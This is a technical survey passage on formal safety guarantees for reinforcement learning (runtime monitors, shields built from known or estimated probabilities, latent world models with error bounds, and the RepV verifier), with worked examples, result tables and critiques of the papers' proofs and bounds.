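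The software then derives two runtime tests from the proved model. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is in the permitted set. The model monitor checks whether the last observed movement agrees with the equations. For example, a car that accelerates from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² for half a second should reach 11 m/s. If it reaches only 10.4 m/s, perhaps because the road is icy, the model monitor reports a mismatch.

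As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. After a mismatch, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the equations are accurate and the learner observes the full state, every state it reaches during and after training is safe.

They tested the method with Q-learning on simulated cruise control. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable:

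| Result | With monitors | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows at a steady distance | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car still lost its leader from 96% of the starting states. The paper's text reports fewer such cases with monitors than without, but its figures show more. Neither learner had learned the task well. The ordinary learner followed steadily even less often than the monitored one, so excessive caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

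In another test, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together in 5% of steps. The equations did not allow for this, so the theorem no longer applied. Even so, the policy learned with monitors crashed from only 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary policy.

### When the learner sees only images

Fulton and Platzer's monitors need exact positions and speeds. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to learners that receive images. The policy uses the whole image. A separate object detector extracts only the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and the controller monitor uses these positions to check each action. If an action fails the check, the program replaces it with a random safe one. The team trained the detector on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each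 object onto a background.

One of their examples gives the rule for a point that moves toward an obstacle. It may choose acceleration a if

2B(g − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

where g is the gap to the obstacle, v the speed, B the strongest braking, T the longest time until the next decision, and ε an allowance for perception error. The rule requires enough room to accelerate at a for time T and then brake to a stop. With v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, g − ε must exceed the following distances:

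| Action | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| Brake fully | 40 |
| Hold speed | 50 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 54.35 |

If the detector can misplace the vehicle and the obstacle by half a metre each, ε is 1 metre, so each action needs a gap 1 metre longer.

The team compared their method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simple simulated tasks. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

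| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, with check | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's, avoid O's | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up a space | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the clean-up task, hitting an obstacle creates more mess, and the agent earns reward for clearing it away. The reward therefore encourages unsafe behavior, but the check prevents it without changing the reward. The X's in the first task show why separate abstractions are useful. The policy's input has to include them because they give reward, but the detector does not detect them because they are harmless.

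Hunt and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if the detector places every safety-relevant object within ε of its true position, the model covers the real motion of these objects, and at least one safe action is always available. They call these assumptions mild, but the assumption about the detector is strong on a busy street, because it requires the detector never to miss a pedestrian.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

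The car's shield relied on the brakes always working. If they can fail, no moving state is completely safe, and the shield needs a limit on the probability of a crash. Engineers rarely know how likely the brakes are to fail, so they have to estimate this from data.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for robust MDPs, which give a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. Interval MDPs are a special case. For each state s, the method computes an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a violation, assuming the safest action and the worst probabilities in the set. The bound is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state it can be as low as

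β(s) = min over actions a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′)

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities. If the property depends on the past, s also includes the state of an automaton that tracks it.

Suppose each attempt to brake fails with a probability between 0 and 0.01, and a failure leaves the car's speed unchanged. At speed 2 with one free cell, the car has to brake successfully twice in a row, so β is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. With three free cells, braking at once carries a risk of about 0.0002, while holding the speed leaves the car with one free cell and a risk of 0.0199.

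If the limit is 0.01, the car may hold its speed there with a probability of at most about 0.497, because 0.497 × 0.0199 + 0.503 × 0.0002 is just under 0.01. The shield therefore restricts the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. It also tracks the remaining risk budget and divides it among the possible next states, giving each at least β.

The ranges come from repeated trials in a simulator. If the brakes work in all 10 trials, a 95% confidence interval for their failure probability runs from 0 to 0.31. With three free cells, even the safest action then has a bound of 0.18, so no shield can meet the limit. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the interval runs from 0 to 0.0037. Holding the speed then has a bound of 0.0073, so the shield permits it every time. The real method uses wider intervals because it estimates many probabilities at once.

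Trials alone cannot rule out an outcome that has not yet occurred, so the method requires either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one. For example, suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to more than 0.95, less than 0.05 remains, so no other transition is possible.

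For the shield to be sound, its abstraction must meet these conditions for any two merged states:

- The same labels are true in both.
- The same actions are available in both.
- Each action has the same set of possible probabilities over the abstract next states.

Rewards don't appear in these conditions, so the shield may merge states that a learner has to keep apart. Bin 8 of the gearbox breaks the third condition because a downshift at 4,000 RPM always leads to bin 11 and one at 4,499 RPM always leads to bin 12. An engineer can restore the condition by giving every state in the bin the same larger set that includes both outcomes. The shield is then sound, but it blocks every downshift from bin 8 if the limit on the probability of over-revving is 1 in 100,000.

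Collecting more data does not solve this problem. The interval for a downshift from bin 8 would narrow around the average risk over the sampled engine speeds, but the true risk at any particular speed is 0 or 1. The intervals account for too few samples, but not for merging states that behave differently. The theorem about unknown environments therefore assumes that the abstraction meets the conditions in the real environment.

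If it does, and the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges, every policy that follows the shield meets the safety limit. A further theorem guarantees almost no loss of reward, but it applies only when each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to only one detailed sequence. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut with a 2% crash risk only when it carries an urgent parcel, which is half the time, so its overall risk is 1%. If the safety model does not record urgency, a shield with a 1% limit prevents the robot from always taking the shortcut with urgent parcels, even though that policy meets the limit.

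Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and a small Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the safety limits, and the reward approached that of a shield with known probabilities as the samples increased. With too few samples, they could not build some shields, for example in a Pacman variant with slippery movement. Shields that used single estimates instead of ranges often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a limit on rare violations, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

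### From known dynamics to a latent world model

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, trains two policies. The task policy seeks reward, and the backup policy tries only to avoid violations. The shield accepts an action from the task policy if the risk of a violation stays below a limit for that step, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. How much the shield guarantees depends on how it calculates that risk:

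| Knowledge of the dynamics | How the shield calculates the risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| exact probabilities | model checking | from the first step of training |
| probabilities estimated from experience | model checking of the estimated model | with high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| no model | a learned estimate of the risk | only as learning converges |
| DreamerV3's latent world model | simulated futures in the latent | only if the world model is accurate enough |

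Leaving out a constant factor, the proof requires (H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ) visits to every pair of state and action. Here H is the number of steps that the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are misleading. For the 84-state car with three actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 700 million visits to every pair.

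Under the basic theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε and the step limits add up to at most ε. But the proof leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy acts. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each of two steps has a limit of 0.005. Every action in the first step carries a risk of 0.009, which is above the limit, so the backup policy acts. In the second step, the backup policy could avoid all risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.0049, and the shield accepts it. The total risk is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.0049, or about 0.014, which exceeds ε. The argument supports a weaker bound, the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, which is less than 2ε.

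The next table shows the return and then the share of safe episodes for four small tasks. The column without a shield gives the results for ordinary Q-learning.

| Task and required safety | No shield | Exact probabilities | Estimated probabilities | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 0.96 | −0.02 / 0 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −21.7 / 0.961 |
| Bridge crossing, 0.95 | 0.30 / 0.368 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 0.998 |
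| Color bomb, 0.99 | 32.7 / 0 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 26.5 / 0.979 |
| Mini Pacman, 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.396 | 1.00 / 0.997 | 0.06 / 0.984 | 0.91 / 0.894 |

When the shield had exact probabilities, it met the safety requirements to within measurement error and, in Mini Pacman, did not reduce the agent's reward. When the shield had to estimate them, the agent lost nearly all its reward in that game and still fell slightly short of the safety requirement. Without a model, the agent kept most of its reward but broke the safety requirement in more than 10% of episodes.

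Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their exact version with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a risk budget among the next states, as the robust shields do. ProbShield has the stronger optimality theorem, but it earned less reward on all four tasks, for example 19.0 instead of 26.3 on color bomb. They attribute the lower reward to ProbShield's more complicated set of actions, which makes learning harder.

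For tasks with images, the shield simulates 512 futures in DreamerV3's latent space and counts how many contain a violation. The agent plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, and steers simulated vehicles around hazards in Safety Gym.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with shield | Violation rate without shield | Violation rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
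| Seaquest, general safety rules | 2,440 | 3,140 | 0.00053 | 0.00044 |
| Seaquest, surface within 30 steps of collecting a diver | 2,440 | 2,700 | 0.00179 | 0.00025 |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal1 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal2 | 20.6 | 7.9 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Safety Gym, CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.084 | 0.004 |

The shield cut violations by about 90% or more in Safety Gym, but returns fell by 22% to 62%. In Seaquest, the returns varied so much between runs that the apparent gains may be due to chance.

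The theorem gives no useful safety bound for these results, because the shield allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode. This version also uses the same world model for the shield and the task policy, so the two abstractions are no longer separate, although the model's training includes a loss for predicting violations. If the model's latent state leaves out a hazard, simulating more futures will not reveal it.

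### How far to trust a hand-built model

The main objection to shields is that a proof about a safety model protects the real system only if the model is right and the system correctly identifies its current state in that model. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, similarly concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only when their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics accurately represent the task. If the engineers of Delgrange's warehouse robot leave forklifts out of the safety model, the shield will permit the dangerous shortcut.

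People can read a small safety model and look for omissions. For example, an engineer can see that the car's model contains only speed and free cells, and can ask whether anything else might enter the road. Nobody can inspect a latent representation this way. But an engineer who never thought of forklifts may not notice that the model omits them.

Fulton and Platzer's model monitor can detect some errors while the robot is running, but only after the real system has departed from the model. An unexpected forklift doesn't change how the robot moves, so a monitor of the robot's motion would detect nothing before the collision. Detecting the forklift earlier requires a model that includes a testable statement about other objects, such as "nothing else in this aisle moves", and a sensor on the robot that can test it.

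Robust shields replace guessed probabilities with measured ranges, but people still have to choose the states, labels and actions. Hunt and colleagues allow for a detector that places an object slightly wrong, but not for one that misses it. Peper and colleagues measure how often each estimation error occurs. Their method could replace the assumed limit on perception error with data, though only for conditions like those tested. A separate safety encoder, as in Mootz and colleagues' maze, could replace the hand-written map, but the guarantee would then be statistical.

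These replies reduce what has to be correct, although they don't remove the objection. The proof does not depend on the learner's encoder, value estimates or reward. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, in its corrected form, holds for any task policy, including one that always proposes the most dangerous action.

### What a shield costs in safe actions

A shield blocks safe actions whenever it can't distinguish them from unsafe ones, for example because of sensor error. If the gearbox's engine speed reading can be wrong by 5%, the shield has to block downshifts whenever the reading is above about 4,071 RPM. When the reading is exact, blocking downshifts between 4,071 and 4,285 RPM is unnecessary.

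Another cause is the way a shield spreads its risk budget over time. Dividing a limit of 0.01 equally over 100 steps allows a risk of only 0.0001 per step. The agent must then refuse a necessary action with a risk of 0.005, even if every other step is risk-free. Goodall and Belardinelli reduce this problem by carrying unused budget forward, subtracting only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

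The color bomb results show roughly how much return the agent loses when the dynamics are unknown. The return fell from 32.7 without a shield to 26.3 with a shield that used exact probabilities. Part of this drop comes from enforcing the requirement, which the unshielded agent violated in every episode. The further drop to 23.2 with estimated probabilities is mostly due to uncertainty about the dynamics. In Mini Pacman, almost the entire loss was due to this uncertainty.

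Restrictions can also help the learner. The flag-collecting robot needed far fewer episodes with a checked plan, and the cruise control agent in Hunt and colleagues' test earned a reward of 967 with restrictions and 529 without them. Refusing an action saves time if the action would have ended the episode or led nowhere.

The main results in these papers cover returns and violations, but not how many safe actions the shields refused. Some of the return lost in Safety Gym may have come from routes through hazards, which the shield correctly refused, so the loss doesn't show how many refusals were unnecessary. Counting the refused safe actions directly, as Mootz and colleagues did in their maze, would show this.

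## Learning a model whose distance from the real system is bounded

A shield needs a hand-written safety model. The third remedy is instead to learn a single small model from experience, let the policy act on its states, run the model checker on it, and measure how far it departs from the real system. If the departure is small enough, a result about the model also holds approximately for the system. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) developed this approach for systems with unknown equations. The approach needs only recorded runs, for example from a simulator.

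### A latent model with labels

The encoder φ maps each real state to a string of bits. Nine bits give 512 latent states and 16 bits give 65,536, few enough for model checkers such as PRISM and Storm to handle. The encoder copies some of the bits, the labels, from the real state and learns only the rest. A latent MDP gives a reward and transition probabilities for every latent state and action.

Copying the labels changes which distinctions the encoder is trained to keep. In the gearbox, one of the bits would be *overrev*, and the model has to predict that bit along with the rest of the next latent state. If the encoder merges all of bin 8, the model can at best give every downshift there a 43% chance of breaking the limit, which is inaccurate for each one. Splitting the bin at 4,286 RPM removes this error, even if the reward is the same on both sides. But the incentive to split is weak if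 the software rarely shifts down in bin 8.

The team first trains an ordinary neural policy and records its runs. It then fits the encoder, the latent MDP and a latent policy to those runs. The latent policy learns to imitate the original, a process called distillation, but chooses its actions from the latent state alone. The guarantees apply only to the latent policy, so that policy has to control the system.

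### From two losses to a bound

Two losses measure how far the latent MDP is from reality:

L_R = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = average of D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

R and P are the real rewards and transition probabilities, and R̄ and P̄ are those of the latent MDP. φP is the distribution of the encoded next state after the real system takes a step. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the latent policy runs in the real system for a long time.

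For a property such as "the engine eventually over-revs", let V(s) be its discounted probability in the real system, so that a failure at step t counts γᵗ. V̄ is the same quantity in the latent MDP. Then

average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ)

To see why, let G be the average gap. The gap in one state is at most γ times the gap in the next state, plus γ times the error in predicting that next state. Over a long run, next states have the same distribution as current ones, so G ≤ γG + γL_P. Solving for G gives the bound. The bound for rewards has the same form but also includes L_R.

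Suppose the transition loss is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99. Since the discounted probability always lies between 0 and 1, a model that is off by only 1% per step gives almost no guarantee. With γ = 0.9, the same loss gives a bound of 0.09, but a failure 50 steps away has a weight of only about 0.5%.

### Estimating the losses from runs

Nobody can calculate L_P directly, because the real transition probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit on it. At each step, they look up the probability that the latent MDP gave to the latent state that actually followed, and subtract it from 1. The average of these numbers is the estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, the estimates of both losses are within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ after

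T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, that is 33,424 steps. The number does not depend on how many states there are, whereas the shields of Goodall and Belardinelli needed many visits to every pair of state and action. The saving is possible because the result concerns only an average. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent samples, and consecutive steps of one run are not independent.

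The estimate usually stays well above zero, for two reasons. The first is a real loss of precision. Suppose the engine gains 100 RPM per step, so that it stays in bin 8 from four fifths of the positions in that bin and leaves from the rest. The latent MDP can only predict "stay" with probability 0.8, so the average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, even though the engine is deterministic.

The other reason is that the estimate counts real randomness as error. If a random event happens in one step out of 100 and the latent MDP predicts it with the correct probability, L_P is 0. But the estimate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, which gives a useless bound of 1.96 for γ = 0.99.

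In the 2021 experiments, the estimated transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these losses limit the difference in value between the model and the real system. But their formula gives a limit of γ/(1 − γ) times the loss, or 99 times the loss for γ = 0.99.

### Results on five control tasks

The 2021 method was hard to train because its encoder tended to collapse, mapping everything to one or two latent states. Preventing this took extra loss terms and two phases of training. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) put the two losses directly into the training objective, which avoided the collapse and made distillation up to ten times faster.

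They also corrected an error in how the model predicted labels. The earlier version predicted each bit independently. In their example, the next state is either a goal or unsafe, each with probability ½, and never both. A model with independent bits gives probability ¼ to a state that is both and ¼ to a state that is neither. The new version predicts the bits one after another, each depending on the bits before it.

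The table shows the policies they verified with γ = 0.99. "Failure" is the discounted probability of failing before the episode ends, calculated in the latent MDP. The last column applies the formula above to the estimated loss.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
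| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

These bounds rule out nothing, because the true value can't differ from the calculated one by more than 1 anyway. The failure values may still be close to the true ones, but the bounds don't show that they are. Discounting also makes the failure values smaller than ordinary failure probabilities. For example, if every cart-pole failure happened at step 200, a discounted value of 0.032 would mean that about 24% of runs fail.

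The losses are still useful for comparing models. Delgrange and colleagues selected the policy with the best trade-off between return and loss for each task. The lunar lander had by far the smallest loss, and the difference between its return in the latent MDP and its real return was also much smaller than for the other tasks. The ranking is not reliable, though, because the acrobot had the largest loss but a smaller difference in return than the cart-pole. Distillation was laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

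### From single rooms to a whole task

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on the latent states from the start, so it needs no separate imitation step. Training alternates between improving the policy with deep Q-learning and improving the encoder and latent MDP. The policy therefore learns on the same states that the verifier will use, as it does with the boxes in *Trainify*, but here the program also learns the states.

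The method is for tasks too long to learn in one piece, such as crossing a warehouse with moving forklifts. An engineer supplies a map of the rooms and the doors between them, but no model of what happens inside a room. For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for reaching that exit without entering a bad state. The latent MDP gives the policy's discounted probability of success.

A planner then chooses the exits using a second, very small MDP. The states of this MDP are the doors through which the robot can enter a room, its actions are the possible exits, and its transition probabilities are the success values of the room policies. For example, if the short route goes through two rooms with values 0.9 and 0.8, its value is 0.72. A detour through three rooms with values of 0.95 each is worth about 0.86, so the planner takes the detour. The values can be multiplied because discount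 factors also multiply, so three steps in one room and three in the next give γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. The MDP tracks which door the robot came through because a policy that is safe from one door may hit an obstacle from another.

*Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier workshop version by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, explains that they did not use shields because building them would require complete models of the rooms, which are too large.

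Guarantees for the rooms carry over to the whole task in two steps. A user wants to know the value at the start of a run, not the average over all states. If an episode lasts N steps on average, the reset that begins each episode makes up only 1/N of all steps, and in the worst case the whole average gap is concentrated there. The bound for the start is therefore

N × L_P / (1 − γ)

With a loss of 0.32, N = 100 and γ = 0.99, this is 3,200.

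The second step has to deal with a change in where the robot goes. During training it starts at random places in a room, but during the task it enters through a door, so it visits different states. The bound for the whole task is

N × (L_I + K × average L_P) / (1 − γ)

L_I measures how well the latent model predicts the robot's state on entering a room, and K is a constant that allows for the change in visited states. Training must also have covered every state that the robot can visit during the task. Delgrange and colleagues prove that reducing the losses room by room will eventually make the predictions for the whole task accurate. They show that a suitable K exists but not how large it is, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical error bound for a particular controller.

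They tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, where the agent received an image and its own speed, angle and health. In both, adversaries moved between rooms. They trained only four policies per environment, one for each direction, and reused them unchanged as they added rooms and adversaries. Ordinary deep Q-learning struggled with the nine-room grid even with extra rewards to guide it.

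| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Runs that succeeded | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 life point | 9 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 3 life points | 9 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 7 life points | 49 | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

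The two values are discounted, so they are lower than the success rates. In Doom they agree well, which is impressive for a model learned partly from images. In the grid world, the prediction was too high in all five set-ups, by a factor of 1.8 to about 760. Delgrange and colleagues call these predictions consistent because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. But the success rate isn't discounted, so a prediction below it can still be badly wrong.

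In the second row, the latent model's timing seems to be wrong. A success rate of 70% and a value of 0.010 mean that successful runs took at least 420 steps on average. If every run succeeded and took equally long, a value of 0.434 would correspond to about 83 steps.

The estimated losses were between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom and between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world. Even before multiplying by the episode length, they give bounds of 32 to 77. The bound therefore did not guarantee the good agreement in Doom, which was found by testing on simulated runs.

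### The policies and states that the bound covers

The average loss can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. In the earlier example, merging states A and B gave a crash probability of 0.005, which is wrong by 0.005 in A and by 0.495 in B. Because 99% of visits are to A, the average loss is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.0099. This is excellent by the standards of the measured losses, but the model gives B a crash probability of 0.005 when the true value is 0.5.

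There is also a bound for two particular states s₁ and s₂ that share a latent state:

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

Here ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in s. If the policy visits s₁ once in 10,000 steps, the bound is more than 10,000 times the average bound. In a continuous space, the probability of being in any given state is usually zero, so the bound is infinite. Rarely visited states are often the ones that matter for safety, because a good policy avoids danger.

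The bound has an advantage over trusting a model estimated from old data. The losses depend on where the latent policy goes, so the team has to measure them while that policy is running. If a new policy always takes the road to B, the loss on those visits rises to 0.495 and reveals the error. But the old guarantee does not apply to the new policy, and measuring the new loss means letting the policy crash, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

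The bound is far too loose for rare failures. To establish the gearbox's limit of 1 in 100,000 with γ = 0.99, the transition loss would have to be below about 10⁻⁷, a million times smaller than the smallest loss in the tables. Sampling is also an obstacle, because the 2025 paper's formula requires about 147 million transitions to estimate the bound on the average gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 10⁻⁵ requires a million times as many, which would take more than four and a half years at a million simulated steps per second. Sharper statistical methods need fewer samples when the estimated loss is close to zero, but the loss never gets that low in a random environment.

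### A proposal for verifiable world models

Delgrange acknowledges in the 2026 proposal that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative. They also usually assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored everything. The proposal is for agents that check and correct their world model while they learn, and most of it is still a plan:

| Part | What earlier work has shown | What remains planned |
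|---|---|---|
| Error of the abstraction | how to estimate it for a fixed policy | updating it as the agent explores and changes its policy |
| Changes of policy | theorems on when a change is safe with a deep world model | practical algorithms that also use the world model to choose actions |
| Rewards | a temporal logic with discounting that agents can learn from samples | compact reward models built from such formulas |
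| New situations | planning with separately trained rooms | a language model that writes new world models for a model checker to test |

The plan for changing the policy builds on safe policy improvement. The agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one in all of them. This already works for small problems with a finite table of states, but it needs a lot of data.

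In the last part, a language model would write a small program in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM. The checker would test the program against the specification and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. If a corridor in the warehouse is blocked, for example, the robot could get a new model without retraining. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent and that repeated checks may take too long. As with a hand-built safety model, only new observations can show whether a program describes the real warehouse.

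Updating the error estimates would help when the policy changes, but it would not by itself tighten the bounds, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) and the lower limit on the estimated loss would remain.

### Predicting what a verifier would decide

A latent space can also be trained using a verifier's results without being a model of the system. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses one to judge whether a robot's plan follows a rule written in ordinary language. Each plan is a short program that calls functions such as "stop".

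For training, Yang and colleagues wrote 15 rules in both English and temporal logic. A language model took each of 400 plans with one of the rules, classified the plan as compliant or not, and generated a reason. The model checker NuSMV then determined the correct answer. A small network learned to map the plan and the reason to a latent of 10 numbers, in which a flat boundary separates the cases the language model classified correctly from those it got wrong. Yang and colleagues call the correctly classified cases "safe", so even a plan that runs over a pedestrian is "safe" if the language model correctly classifies it as breaking the rule.

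For a new plan and rule, RepV keeps the language model's answer if the latent falls on the "right" side and reverses it otherwise. In one test, the language model wrongly answered that a plan for crossing an intersection failed to avoid pedestrians. RepV reversed the answer with a stated confidence of 97.1%, and NuSMV confirmed that the new answer was correct.

RepV agreed with the model checker, NuSMV, in at least 95% of cases for a driving simulator and a similar ground robot, and in at least 90% for a walking robot and a drone. Each test used 40 plans and 5 rules, so 90% agreement means up to 20 wrong answers in 200. RepV is slower, taking 2.5 seconds per plan compared with less than 0.1 seconds for NuSMV, but it does not need anyone to translate a new rule into logic.

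Yang and colleagues describe the stated confidence as a probabilistic guarantee. They calculate it from a separate set of 400 plans, as the share of correct plans among those at least as close to the center of their group as the new plan. This can be too high for a plan far from the center. Suppose 90 plans lie close to the center and 99% of them are correct, while 10 lie further out and only half are correct. A plan at the outer edge then receives a confidence of about 94%, even though plans like it are correct only half the time. Like conformal calibration, the calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which may not be true for a new type of robot.

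The latent MDPs and RepV therefore offer different kinds of assurance. A model checker proves a result about a latent MDP, but how well that MDP matches the real system is uncertain. RepV proves nothing about a new plan, and even a correct prediction only matches what NuSMV would have concluded from its own model of the robot's surroundings. RepV's scores can still help improve a planner. One trained on high-scoring plans followed the rules 10 to 20 percentage points more often than planners trained in other ways. That result is solid because the test plans were judged with NuSMV and hand-written formulas.

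### Who checks the labels

All the bounds on latent MDPs assume that the labels in the latent state are correct. To meet this condition, Delgrange and colleagues assume that the labeling function is known and copy its output into the latent state. The assumption is reasonable in a simulator, which can compute whether the pole has fallen, and in Doom, where the agent's health is part of its input.

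A robot has to get its labels from sensors, which can be wrong. RepV's rule about yielding to pedestrians, for example, forbids movement after a function reports a pedestrian, so a plan can satisfy the formula and still hit someone the function missed. A latent MDP would have the same problem. If a contact sensor registers nine out of ten collisions, a true collision risk of 1% appears in the data as 0.9%. The transition loss doesn't show the difference, because the latent MDP can predict the faulty sensor's readings perfectly.

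Sometimes the observation doesn't contain the label, as with the wax temperature in Kim and colleagues' test, so a classifier can only guess it. The classifier's error rate has to be measured in a separate test against the true state, as Peper and colleagues did for position estimates, and the final risk estimate has to account for that error.
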